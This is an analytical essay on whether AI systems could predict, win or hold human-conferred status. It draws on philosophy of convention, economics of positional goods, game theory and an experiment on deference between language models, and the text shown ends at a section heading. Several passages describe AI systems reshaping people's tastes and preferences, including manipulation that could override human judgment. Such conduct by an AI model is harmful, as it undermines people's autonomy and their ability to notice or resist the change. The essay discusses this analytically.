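# Can AI optimise human-defined value and social status?

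## The claim, the counterargument and the terms they use

Human-defined value is the worth something has because people accept, want or honour it. A banknote, for example, has little use as paper, but it buys lunch because the cashier expects other people to accept it. Fashions, chess titles and literary reputations depend on the same sort of acceptance. So does status, which is a person's standing in a group, shown in the respect, deference and attention they receive.

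Computer programs overtook the best human players of chess and Go years ago. Those games have fixed rules and results that anyone can check. People disagree about whether AI systems could do as well where a human audience decides what counts as winning and may later change its mind. Some hold that taste and status will therefore stay human, however capable machines become. Others reply that a machine can learn what an audience likes and also change what it likes. The word "optimise" adds to the difficulty because people in this dispute use it in several senses. Strictly, to optimise is to choose actions that score as high as possible on a stated objective, whoever set it.

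A prize for novels makes the jobs easier to tell apart. Suppose publishers enter 120 books a year, and five judges read them and name one winner. The judges are the immediate audience, the people whose judgement confers status in the contest. Readers, critics and other novelists form a wider audience, which may respect the prize or stop respecting it.

### The claim

One version of the claim contrasts everyday choices with board games. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Mind Matters (2021), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, argued that such a program cannot handle ordinary human choices, because there are no board positions to test by the billion and no certainty about what counts as winning. Someone choosing between tacos and sushi follows no rules that a program could learn, and an economy contains millions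 of such people.

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects the best AI to surpass people at tasks that depend on facts. But facts can't settle a conflict between one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet. Once people have worked out the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people. Schneier thinks people will probably continue to make the fundamental value judgements.

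Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, emphasises affection instead. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that people have a lasting advantage because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care much about machines. The technology industry's favourite word is now "taste". In *Why We Like Things* (2026), Celine Nguyen quotes Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who expects taste to matter more because people will differ mainly in what they choose to make once anyone can make anything.

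The combined argument is that a novel becomes the best of its year because the judges choose it, not because of anything in its text. They can change their minds, and boredom with whatever won last time is an ordinary reason to do so. If a machine is built to score well by last year's standard, people can change that standard, and may do so precisely because the machine has met it. Even if the machine keeps up, the judges can still say they always meant to honour a person's achievement.

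The claim is often made alongside a weaker argument, that people should keep certain roles because machines cannot match the quality of their work. In *you can just say it*, the blogger noperator warns against relying on this argument, because it makes human worth depend on a gap in quality that is closing. The claim does not depend on that gap, since someone who holds it can accept that a machine writes the better novel and still deny that the machine can win what novelists compete for.

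### The counterargument

Judges may be predictable even when they choose freely. If a panel has preferred long historical novels for a decade, a forecaster can use that pattern without knowing the reason for it, and can also use the judges' tendency to get bored with last year's winner. Nguyen reports a reply of this kind from the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, who points out that language models already have judgements of taste built into them, because their makers train them on literary criticism and on people's ratings of the models' answers.

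In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Philip Su (2026) argues that some people use "taste" to mean whatever current AI cannot yet do, or some quality that only humans could have by definition. Claims about taste in this sense cannot be disproved or used to predict anything. Other people mean a sense of what the public will love. Su accepts that Steve Jobs had this sense and that AI would make someone like him even more powerful, but thinks almost everyone else who claims to have it does no better than AI.

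The other half of the counterargument is that if judges can change their minds, an AI system could cause them to. When an AI system's actions change what a person wants or believes, the change is called preference influence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), gives a general reason to expect it. Money, rights and gods are cultural artefacts that people made by telling stories and writing laws, and AI can now produce and manipulate language. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adds that a human persuader has to work from their own cultural knowledge, while an AI system can draw on vast records of culture and fit its approach to particular individuals and groups. Altman, though confident about human affections, describes social media feeds as systems that understand people's short-term preferences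 and exploit them against their long-term ones.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people judge a culture by preferences that the same culture formed in them. If AI systems gradually altered those preferences, people would experience the change as wanting different things, and they might never feel the loss that would make them resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the extreme case as manipulation that can "reliably override human judgment and values". So the judges' freedom to change their minds, which was supposed to keep the prize out of a machine's reach, also lets a machine influence their votes, even though they would still vote sincerely.

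Both arguments are about what machines could do, and neither establishes how well any machine does it. In places they address different questions, partly because "status" has several meanings.

### Status, rank and positional goods

*The Significance of Status* (Ridgeway and Markus, 2022) describes status as inequality based on esteem, honour and respect. It distinguishes status from wealth, which is based on owning things, and from power, which comes from controlling positions in organisations. For example, everyone in a meeting may wait for one colleague's opinion even though she has the same salary and job title as the rest. Her status consists of what the others believe about her and know one another to believe, so she cannot give it to herself.

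Rank is narrower than status. It is a position in an ordering of people, which one person can gain only if another loses it. A runner who moves up from fourth place to third pushes someone else down to fourth. Readers can raise the status of several novelists by respecting them more, without demoting anyone in particular, but they cannot rank two of them first, and neither intelligence nor computing power can change that.

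The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), distinguish prestige, which is deference that others give freely, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, illustrate the difference with two businessmen. Henry Ford II ran the Ford Motor Company through outbursts and humiliation, and reminded those who contradicted him that his name was on the building. His subordinates complied because he controlled things they needed. The investor Warren Buffett has admirers who defer to him because they want to learn from him. Other executives travel to Nebraska to hear his advice, and his admirers' opinions drift towards his. One person can have both kinds of standing. A teacher who hands out rewards and punishments, for example, may frighten some pupils and have the respect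 of others.

The dispute about AI is over prestige. An AI system in charge of a company's payroll could presumably make employees do as it required, and nobody who holds the claim needs to deny it. What they deny is that people would freely look up to the system, as readers look up to a novelist. (Cheng and colleagues count dominance as a type of status too. In the dispute over AI, "status" nearly always means the freely given kind.)

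A related idea from economics is the positional good, whose worth to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Robert Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, explains it with two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house. The second is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, and most people choose the four weeks. Housing is therefore strongly positional and holiday time much less so. Frank compares spending on positional goods to an arms race, because each side's extra spending cancels the other's and leaves both with less for everything else.

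The novel prize is extremely positional, because a medal that went to all 120 entries would be worth very little. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* (1976), which gave positional goods their name, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desire for distinction. This is why status comes up so often in predictions about a rich, automated future. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* disputes a common form of the prediction, which is that once machines have ended material scarcity, status will be the only scarce thing left and people will spend their time competing for it.

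### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory gives exact meanings to the parts of a "status game", which is otherwise a loose phrase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, whether that outcome is money, winning or feeling guilty. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

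Two hunters must each choose between deer and hare. If both hunt deer, each gets a payoff of 2. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses deer alone gets 0. Both hunting deer and both hunting hare are equilibria, since a hunter who switched alone would drop from 2 to 1 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Conventions, which are rules people follow because they expect others to follow them, are stable in a similar way, though other rules would have worked.

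In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two finalists competing for a single medal are in roughly that position. The judges aren't playing a zero-sum game, because they all want to settle on a winner even though they disagree about the books.

To solve a game, a theorist normally takes the players' payoffs as given. In these terms, the claim is that the audience can change the payoffs during play, and the counterargument is that a machine can help change them.

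### Four tasks under one word

Suppose now that somebody asks whether an AI system could optimise the novel prize. There are at least four things they might mean.

They might mean predicting approval. The system reads the 120 entries and the record of past winners and predicts which book the judges will choose. It doesn't need anyone's respect, enter the contest or limit the judges' freedom to choose. How hard this is depends on the standard. Mind Matters denied that AlphaZero could forecast all future human preferences and decisions, which no person can do either. Su asks only whether AI can guess what the public will love as well as an able product manager can. A system could easily meet Su's standard without being able to forecast every preference and decision.

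Optimising status might mean winning under existing rules, which for a literary prize requires a novel that the judges put first. Skill at prediction helps, because the system can discard drafts the judges would dislike, but picking the best of 120 finished books is a different task from writing a better one. It also matters whom the system is working for. If a novelist submits the machine's text under her own name and wins, the machine has optimised her status rather than its own. If the machine is the named author, a rule requiring a human author is enough to disqualify the same book.

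A system can also change the rules or tastes so that the judges come to favour the novel. It might write criticism that makes a neglected style look serious, recommend certain books to the readers from whom future judges will come, or help a publisher lobby the prize's trustees over who may enter. Nobody has to intend the whole effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* gives the example of a system that promotes vaccination and, in doing so, shifts attitudes to medical authority and scientific expertise. A system whose only goal was to sell more novels could similarly shift literary taste.

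The remaining task is for the AI to hold status itself. The wider audience would have to respect the machine as a novelist, which winning does not guarantee. One commenter on *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* observes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, lacks high status, as do athletes who take drugs to improve their performance. The commenter expects people to bar AIs from their status games, much as sports separate competitors by weight, and to find a machine's superiority unremarkable even where they let it compete. Another commenter compares the contest to toddlers playing basketball against professionals.

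The essay takes the opposite view. It asks the reader to imagine discovering that a close friend had always been a robot, and suggests that most people would still care about the friend. It predicts that people will come to accept AIs as friends, partners and competitors as AIs gain better memory and social skill. A middle possibility is that the public might admire a novel-writing machine the way it admires a BMW, but respect it much less than a novelist. Ridgeway and Markus note that objects such as cars acquire status through the people associated with them.

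Altman's remark about whom people care for mainly concerns holding status, and is little evidence of whether a machine could predict the judges' decisions or ghost-write the winning book. Schneier's point is about who should have the final say. People could keep that authority over the prize while a machine predicted their verdicts, wrote the winning books for its clients and shaped the tastes behind the vote. The tasks can also affect one another, because a machine that was good enough at changing tastes might persuade readers to honour machines, and so gain status that its novels alone would never have brought it.

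## What follows from people setting the rules

Neither side disputes that the novel prize exists because people agree to treat it as a prize. The conclusions we can draw about machines depend on how such agreements work, which philosophers have described in some detail.

### How acceptance creates a prize

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle gives the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Kicking a ball into a net counts as a goal in football, and a certain piece of paper counts as a twenty-euro note. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a banknote works as payment only while people keep accepting it. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* ranks this theory among the most influential current accounts of social institutions.

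The formula can apply to its own results. Certain sounds count as a sentence, the sentence may count as a promise, the promise as a legal contract, and the contract as a marriage. In the novel prize, a mark on a ballot counts as a vote, three votes out of five count as a win, and the win obliges the trustees to award the medal. Searle argues that every status function creates powers such as rights and duties. People can create a status function without a procedure. If colleagues refuse to decide anything until Sally arrives, they have made her the boss, although nobody appointed her.

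"Status" in Searle's phrase means a position that people assign, which differs from the respect that novelists compete for. A president whom everyone despises can still veto a law. Searle also allows X to be "a person or an object", so the formula does not exclude machines. If the trustees declared a program the winner and people accepted the declaration, the program would have won, but the declaration could not make readers admire it.

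Searle's formula describes what people accept, but not why each of them keeps accepting it. The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the standard view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together and do not mind where. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

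| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Always meeting at Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, and so is always meeting at Fabio's. Lewis generalised from cases like this. A regular way of behaving in some recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone behaves that way.
2. Everyone expects the others to behave that way.
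3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Each person wants everyone to conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative that each person would want everyone to follow, on the same proviso.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

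A newcomer can use a convention without having helped to make it. A self-driving car in the United States, for example, avoids collisions by keeping right. Changing a convention is harder. Aristotle wrote of money that "it is in our power to change it and make it useless", but that power belongs to a whole community. Shops still accept banknotes if one shopper decides they are worthless, and a prize judge who adopts private criteria may be outvoted. People who follow a convention may not even know that they have a choice. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose language is a convention, but whose religion teaches that no other language is possible. So when defenders of the claim say that people can always change the standard, they are describing something people can do together, once enough of them expect the others to change too.

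Lewis's account works well for the framework of a status contest such as the novel prize, where everyone gains from following the same closing date and method of voting. It explains less about the rivalry between the novelists. Wayne Davis, another philosopher, objects that fashions do not solve coordination problems, because people do not usually care how others dress. Those who dress to stand out do care, but they would rather others did not copy them, which breaks Lewis's fourth condition.

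Bernard Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, asked why anyone would accept rules that make a task harder. A runner who wants to be first across the finish line could save time by cutting across the infield. The runner stays on the track because without that rule there would be no race. Suits builds a definition of game-playing from four parts:

- A goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as being first across a line. Suits calls it the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game.
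- The means that the rules permit. Shooting a boxer would keep him down for a count of ten, but it would not win the match.
- Constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient means of reaching the goal.
- The lusory attitude, which is the knowing acceptance of those rules just so that the activity can take place.

His shorter version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

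Suits adds that players and spectators of a sport must find what the participants do admirable in some way. He thinks almost any skill earns a little admiration, even swallowing goldfish, while Russian roulette earns only morbid fascination. But how hard an obstacle is depends on who faces it. Writing 100,000 words may not be much of a test for a machine, just as a marathon course is no test for a motorbike. Readers could therefore have a reason, unrelated to the book's quality, not to admire a machine for writing it.

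### Why human rules do not keep machines out

Chess, whose rules were all invented by people, is a counterexample to versions of the claim that conclude a machine cannot optimise under rules just because people made them. Once people have defined checkmate, a program can check for it as reliably as it can check a sum. *I Married a Computer* (Searle, 1999) describes how Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The machine examined 200 million positions a second. It followed possible sequences of play twelve moves deep, and as many as forty in some positions, counting each side's moves separately. It then scored each final position, using about 8,000 factors according to IBM. Positions where it had lost its queen scored low, and those where it had captured its opponent's queen scored high. Working back from these scores, it chose the move that led to the best result. None of these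 steps depends on who invented chess.

A judged contest has no such scoring function because nobody can count the votes before the judges cast them. A machine has to estimate how the judges will respond, as a human publisher does. The contest is difficult for this reason and not because people set the rules, since "the book with the most votes wins" is as clear a rule as the one for checkmate.

A defender of the claim can reply that chess players rarely change their rules, whereas audiences keep revising theirs. This is a better argument, but it depends on how often and how unpredictably the standards change, and it would apply equally if something other than people changed them.

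### Whether a machine can play at all

One can also defend the claim by denying that machines play games at all. Kasparov was consciously studying the board, planning his strategy and no doubt thinking about what victory would mean. Searle argues that none of this happened inside Deep Blue, which shuffled symbols that meant something only to its programmers. Deep Blue also fails Suits's definition of playing a game, because it did not knowingly accept the rules for the sake of having a game.

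Searle imagines a man who knows nothing about chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in symbols that stand for chess positions, though the man doesn't know this. He looks up which symbols to pass back, and if the book is good enough, he wins. Searle concludes that winning does not show that the man understands chess, but his example also implies that someone can win without understanding the game. If Searle is right about machines, a machine with no intentions or experience could still win a title against people.

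Searle accepts this and thinks it unimportant. He writes that a steel robot no human could tackle would be irrelevant to human football, and that Deep Blue is just as irrelevant to human chess. (He was reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied that he had discussed Deep Blue to compare human and machine approaches to chess, not as evidence that the computer was more intelligent.) Searle's argument therefore bears on whether people should honour a machine for winning, and gives no reason to expect the machine to lose.

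The game designer Frank Lantz argued in 2024 that a program's lack of understanding can affect the result. He compares a Go program to the printed card that tells a blackjack player when to take another card. The card is a strategy, and the player is the person following it, who can also notice a losing streak, switch strategies or leave the table. Lantz's evidence is that amateurs, including himself, could beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with a simple trick that researchers had discovered. KataGo kept losing because it could not register that it was losing and try something else. Its developers could do both, and Lantz says that their noticing and caring is what playing a game looks like. One of his friends objected that, by the same reasoning, aeroplanes do not fly because they do not flap their wings.

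The KataGo case is good evidence that a superhuman program can have a blind spot that a child would soon notice, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit. Lantz himself calls the problem tractable. His comparison also fits Go programs better than language models. A language model can tell blackjack from gin rummy, and it can revise a plan after reading that the plan failed. It is harder to say whether it cares about winning, but a publisher who wanted the novel prize could provide the motivation.

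### The roles in a status contest

So far we have considered the AI only as a player in a status contest. It could also take other roles, and what it needs depends on the role.

Advising a player is the least demanding role for an AI, and a blackjack strategy card already does it. An AI that tells a novelist which of two endings the judges will prefer needs to be right fairly often and to have a client who takes its advice, but the judges may never learn that it exists.

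To be a player, an AI needs enough ability to compete and organisers who will let it enter. Suits would also require the right attitude, but tournament officials rarely check for it. A machine that is far stronger than its opponents has another problem. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) approach it in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* by looking at how adults play with children, experts with novices and people with animals. An adult may deliberately draw at noughts and crosses to keep a child interested, and the researchers suggest that a superintelligent opponent might similarly aim to entertain us instead of trying to win. People might enjoy such games very much, but winning would earn them little respect if everyone knew the machine had let them win.

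The requirements for a machine judge depend on the contest. A machine that calls tennis balls in or out has to be accurate, and cameras can measure its accuracy. A machine that judges novels has no such fact to match. If its task is to reproduce the verdict the five human judges would have given, it is predicting approval. If it applies its own standard, its verdict counts only when people accept it as a verdict. Searle's formula allows people to accept it, and Isaksen and colleagues include judging human performances among the roles a superintelligence might play in games people design.

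Anyone can draft rules, but a draft becomes the rules of a contest only when people follow it. To make rules, an AI would therefore have to persuade officials to adopt its draft or offer a game that people chose to play. It might have an advantage over a human inventor, because it could recommend the same new format to millions of people and so lead each of them to expect the others to use it, as a convention requires. People may well dispute, though, whether their acceptance counts if an AI manipulated them into it.

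The audience is the hardest role for an AI to fill. A model could read all 120 novels and publish a ranking the same day, but the ranking would confer status only if the novelists and their readers cared about it.

### Barnett's prediction and the replies to it

In *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett expects people to accept AIs as friends, partners and rivals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. He suspects that people who say they could never see an AI as a real friend doubt what AIs will be able to do. Developers can train an AI to have the patience, humour or courage that people want in a companion, and he expects such friendships to become as ordinary as smartphones. In time, AIs might make up most of a person's social connections.

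The thought experiment about a close friend who turns out to have been a robot all along supports part of this prediction, since most people would probably still care about the friend. But they grew fond of the robot while believing it was human, whereas people in Barnett's future would know from the start that they were dealing with AIs. People also love friends who have no prestige, so even if many AIs were well loved, readers might not respect any of them as novelists.

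One commenter on *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* replies that such knowledge changes a relationship even when behaviour stays the same, and compares an AI friend to a psychopath who imitates warmth perfectly. Someone who has angered an authoritarian government and needs a place to hide might go to an old human friend, whose reactions they can predict from their own. They would hesitate to ask an AI, because an overnight update could change it completely without changing its manner. Another commenter expects a general distaste to persist, as it did with nuclear power, which the public rejected for reasons that had little to do with the actual risks.

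The replies about competition are more direct. The commenter who pointed out that Deep Blue lacks high status thinks people would see being an AI as an unfair advantage, and so would either bar AIs from competing or take their victories for granted. People went on playing and following human chess after 1997, which is relevant to both possibilities. Searle credited Deep Blue's victory to its engineers and programmers. Still, Deep Blue only played chess and no one had ever confided in it, so its low status is weak evidence of how people would regard a companion they had talked to every day for ten years.

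The commenter who compared the contest to toddlers playing basketball against professionals argues that two sides are not really competing if one always wins. *Social status games might have compute weight class*, an essay that responds to Barnett, proposes weight classes like those in martial arts. Humans, enhanced humans and AIs could compete against others with similar computing power, much as people today mostly compete with others of similar wealth and background. One commenter on the essay objects that weight classes need a governing body to define them, and that nobody can fully write down the rules of social status games. Another thinks the stronger minds would mostly stay away from small contests because the prizes would not be worth their effort.

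These replies are strongest for contests with a single scale of performance, where an AI's lead would be obvious. They are weaker for the respect people earn by being good company or giving sound advice. Dinner guests aren't ranked, for example, and a guest can earn respect without outdoing the others.

Barnett also objects to the idea that people will fill an automated future with status games because he expects people themselves to change. He expects genetic modification and brain implants first, and then a way to copy minds onto computers, after which people could enlarge their minds or run many copies of themselves. He finds it absurd that such beings would still be preoccupied with status games, especially against ordinary humans. One commenter replies that people often want more intelligence because it brings status, and that the returns from further enhancement will eventually shrink,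 while status competition can absorb any amount of wealth. That seems right about rank, since only one person can come first however enhanced people become. But neither Barnett nor the commenters have evidence about whether enhanced people would still want to come first, since no such minds exist.

### Whether admiration from an AI is worth having

If AIs become part of people's social lives, they might satisfy people's wish for esteem by admiring them. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the classic reason to doubt this in his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). In his story of a lord and a bondsman, two people struggle for recognition until one submits. The lord wins the bondsman's recognition, but it cannot give him what he fought for, because he regards the bondsman as a mere dependant, and recognition counts only when it comes from someone whom one also recognises.

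*Everyone can be high status in utopia* is more optimistic, based on psychology. Its author thinks people get their self-worth from comparisons within their own social circle and are easily persuaded to treat a non-human thing as a person. The author argues that evolution could not produce a precise detector for human beings, so people rely on rough cues, which an artificial admirer could supply better than a human can. The author even imagines a permanent class of contented artificial inferiors. One commenter replies that the idea reveals more about its proposers and their culture than about human nature.

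The optimistic argument is compatible with Hegel's because it is about what would feel satisfying, while his is about what would count as recognition. A lonely person may feel better after praise from a chatbot that praises everyone. But that praise is like a medal given to every entry in a contest, and a novelist who knew the chatbot praised everyone would learn nothing about her book from it.

But Hegel's condition does not require the admirer to be human. Suppose an AI critic had given the novelist's last two books bad reviews, for reasons she came to accept. She might then value its praise for her next book as much as a good editor's. That praise would satisfy her wish for esteem, but it would raise her standing among readers only if they respected the critic too.

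Much therefore depends on whether the AI's opinion is its own. A commenter on Barnett's essay doubts that it could be, because if a company trains an AI to seem independent to please customers who like independent friends, the customers' tastes still shape it. Barnett answers that people who dislike pliable companions will create demand for AIs that are independent in the same functional sense as humans. The commenter replies that people who already have human friends may not want such AIs, and that nobody knows how to train for independence.

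Emilio Barkett (2026) tested what language models defer to in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University. He adapted a 1972 study by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, in which pairs of enlisted men in the US Air Force judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each man saw his partner's answer and could then change his own. Some believed their partner was an officer, and the theory being tested predicted that these men would defer more often, although military rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

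Barkett replaced the airmen with pairs of language models. Both models in a pair rated the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). They received descriptions of each other, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Some pairs were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, and others combined it with the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The descriptions presented the partners either as a senior expert and a junior trainee or as equals. One set of mixed pairs received no description of status. The results cover 2,989 trials, about 500 for each arrangement.

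| Pair (first and second model) | Label of first / second | First deferred | Second deferred | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano | senior / junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano | equal / equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | senior / junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | junior / senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
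| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | equal / equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | none | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

Between identical models, the status labels alone produced a clear hierarchy. Barkett also concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in about three quarters of trials whatever its label. The table gives that conclusion little support. When the labels were equal, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, whereas in a hierarchy of ability the weaker model would defer more. Two different models may have started with different answers more often, which would have given them more chances to defer. The labels may also have had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo.

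The thesis discusses the danger of AIs that seek status, but the experiment did not test for this because Barkett assigned every position and no model could compete for one. Both models were also small or old by the standards of 2026. The most informative result comes from a pilot study in which Barkett gave the models only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience. The gap in deference was 6 points, which chance could easily explain. The 35-point gap appeared after he told the models outright whose judgement should take precedence. Barkett infers that they were following an instruction and not responding to social signals as people do. A novelist could get such deference by typing a sentence into the prompt, and it would be worth little to her, as the bondsman's recognition was to the lord.

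## Limits that bind any optimiser, human or machine

People who care about status can have goals that no possible outcome would satisfy. An AI system would fail to achieve these goals even if it could predict every judge perfectly, write any novel it liked and win readers' respect. A human adviser would fail for the same reason.

### Ranks always have the same total

If we rank five novelists from 1 to 5, their ranks sum to 15, whatever the novelists do. If an AI helps the writer in fourth place climb to second, she gains two places, and the writers who were second and third lose one each.

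Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, use a measure that also covers ties. They divide contestants into classes and score each person by the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. They call this score status, though it measures only rank. Five novelists in five separate classes score 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If one novelist wins a prize and the other four tie, the winner scores 4 and the others −1 each. If everyone gets the same medal, everyone scores 0. The scores add up to zero in all three cases, and the economists show that this holds for any division into classes.

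An AI can raise one client's rank, but not everyone's. The blogger Phil Goetz applied this point to "friendly AI", a hypothetical AI that reliably gives people what they value. He thinks its task is tough if people want things that everyone can have, and impossible if they want to be better than other people.

If Ann and Bob each want to outrank the other, an AI can't satisfy them both, however intelligent it is. It could show each of them a different league table, so that both felt they had won, but at least one of them would be mistaken. If Ann wants to outrank Bob and Bob doesn't care, an AI can satisfy them both.

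### Why both rivals buy help

Competition can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose two novelists, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10 to each, and either can buy AI help for 2. If only one buys help, she is certain to win. If both buy it or neither does, they have equal chances, so the prize is worth 5 to each on average. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B does not buy | B buys |
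|---|---|---|
| A does not buy | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A buys | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B does not buy, A gets 8 by buying and 5 by not buying. If B does buy, A gets 3 by buying and 0 by not buying. Buying is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both buy and each gets 3, although each would have got 5 if neither had bought. Together they have paid 4 to the company that sells the help, and their chances of winning have not changed.

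Help increases a novelist's expected winnings by 5 whether or not her rival has it, so both will buy at any price below 5. At 4.90, each spends nearly all her expected winnings, but at 0.10 she spends almost nothing. Cheap AI could therefore make a single round of this race fairly harmless.

But there may be more than one round. Suppose an improved version comes out, also for 2, and again gives a decisive advantage to anyone who has it alone. Both novelists buy it and end up with 1 each. A third version would leave them with −1 each. They would still buy it, because neither can recover what she has already spent, and the one who stopped would lose the prize as well. Sparrow's *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) describes a similar race in human enhancement. If the technology kept improving quickly, each generation of enhanced people would be in danger of losing out to the next, and people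 might be obsolete by their early twenties.

The example assumes that the help changes only who wins. If it also made the books better, readers might gain more than the novelists lost.

### What economists have shown about these races

Hirsch and Frank both thought that competition for positional goods tends to be wasteful, but they had different goods in mind. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can hardly grow without a loss of quality, such as Old Master paintings, quiet suburbs and leadership jobs. Frank meant goods that people judge largely by comparison. Top places in a ranking are positional in both senses, because their number is, in Frank's words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

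When too many people want one of Hirsch's goods, they may crowd it until it is less pleasant, or bid up its price. They may also face what he called a longer obstacle course. For example, a job that once required one degree may now require two, so applicants study longer for the same number of jobs. The novelists' race is most like this last case.

Tyssedal points out that none of this requires anyone to care about status. Someone who just wants to live by the sea must outbid other people who want the same thing, because coastline is limited. So even a society where nobody cared about status could have wasteful competition, and machines that made factory goods almost free would not end it.

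Frank's own evidence is about American houses. He argues that when the highest earners build bigger houses, people slightly below them come to see bigger houses as normal, and the effect continues down the income scale. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, which Frank says is more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. This fits his account, although houses might have grown for other reasons, such as easier credit. *Assume the Positional*, a published comment on Frank's work, accepts that positional scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action.

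Hopkins and Kornienko (2002), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, modelled the idea as a game. Each person divides an income between a visible good and everything else, and cares about their rank in spending on the visible good. Hopkins and Kornienko prove that in equilibrium everyone spends more on the visible good than they would if they did not care about status, and that everyone is worse off as a result. Richer people still outspend poorer people, so the extra spending does not change anyone's rank. In the version published in 2004, the two economists call the spending "inefficiently high".

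In Hopkins and Kornienko's 2002 version, greater equality makes people on low incomes spend more on the visible good and leaves them worse off, probably because a little extra spending can overtake many people when incomes are close together. Their later paper, *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, finds that raising the incomes of the poorest makes them better off but intensifies competition, so people in the middle can end up worse off even if their incomes have risen too.

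These results assume that people care only about their place in the order. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) assumes instead that they care about the size of the gaps between themselves and others. Competition for status is still wasteful under this assumption, but greater inequality can now make people worse off at every income level. If people also dislike being ahead of others, the pattern of spending that is best for society as a whole leaves the rich worse off than they were under competition, so ending the competition would not always benefit everyone.

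The models also differ on whether growth makes the problem worse. In Hopkins and Kornienko's 2002 model, people in a richer society spend a larger share of their income on the positional good. But *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, finds that price effects can more than cancel people's tendency to want status more as consumption grows. It concludes that there is no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. We therefore can't infer from the arithmetic of rank that people in a rich, automated future would spend their time competing for status.

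Moldovanu and colleagues look at the race from the organiser's side. Each contestant has a private level of ability, and effort costs less for the more able. The organiser decides how many classes there will be and how large each is, and wants as much total effort as possible. The economists prove the following:

- In the best arrangement, the top class always contains exactly one person.
- If ability has what statisticians call an increasing failure rate, every contestant should have a separate rank. The failure rate at ability *a* is *f*(*a*)/(1 − *F*(*a*)), where *f*(*a*) is the density of contestants at that ability and 1 − *F*(*a*) is the share above it.
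- If very able people are rare enough, the organiser should name one winner and treat everyone else alike.

For example, if five contestants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is increasing. The paper's formula then gives a total expected effort of about 6.7 if the organiser publishes a full ranking, twice the 3.3 if the organiser just names a winner. The status scores sum to zero in both cases, so the contestants as a group are worse off by the effort they put in.

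An AI system that ran a contest could use results like these to get more work out of people, but not to give the contestants more rank in total.

### When a group has no favourite

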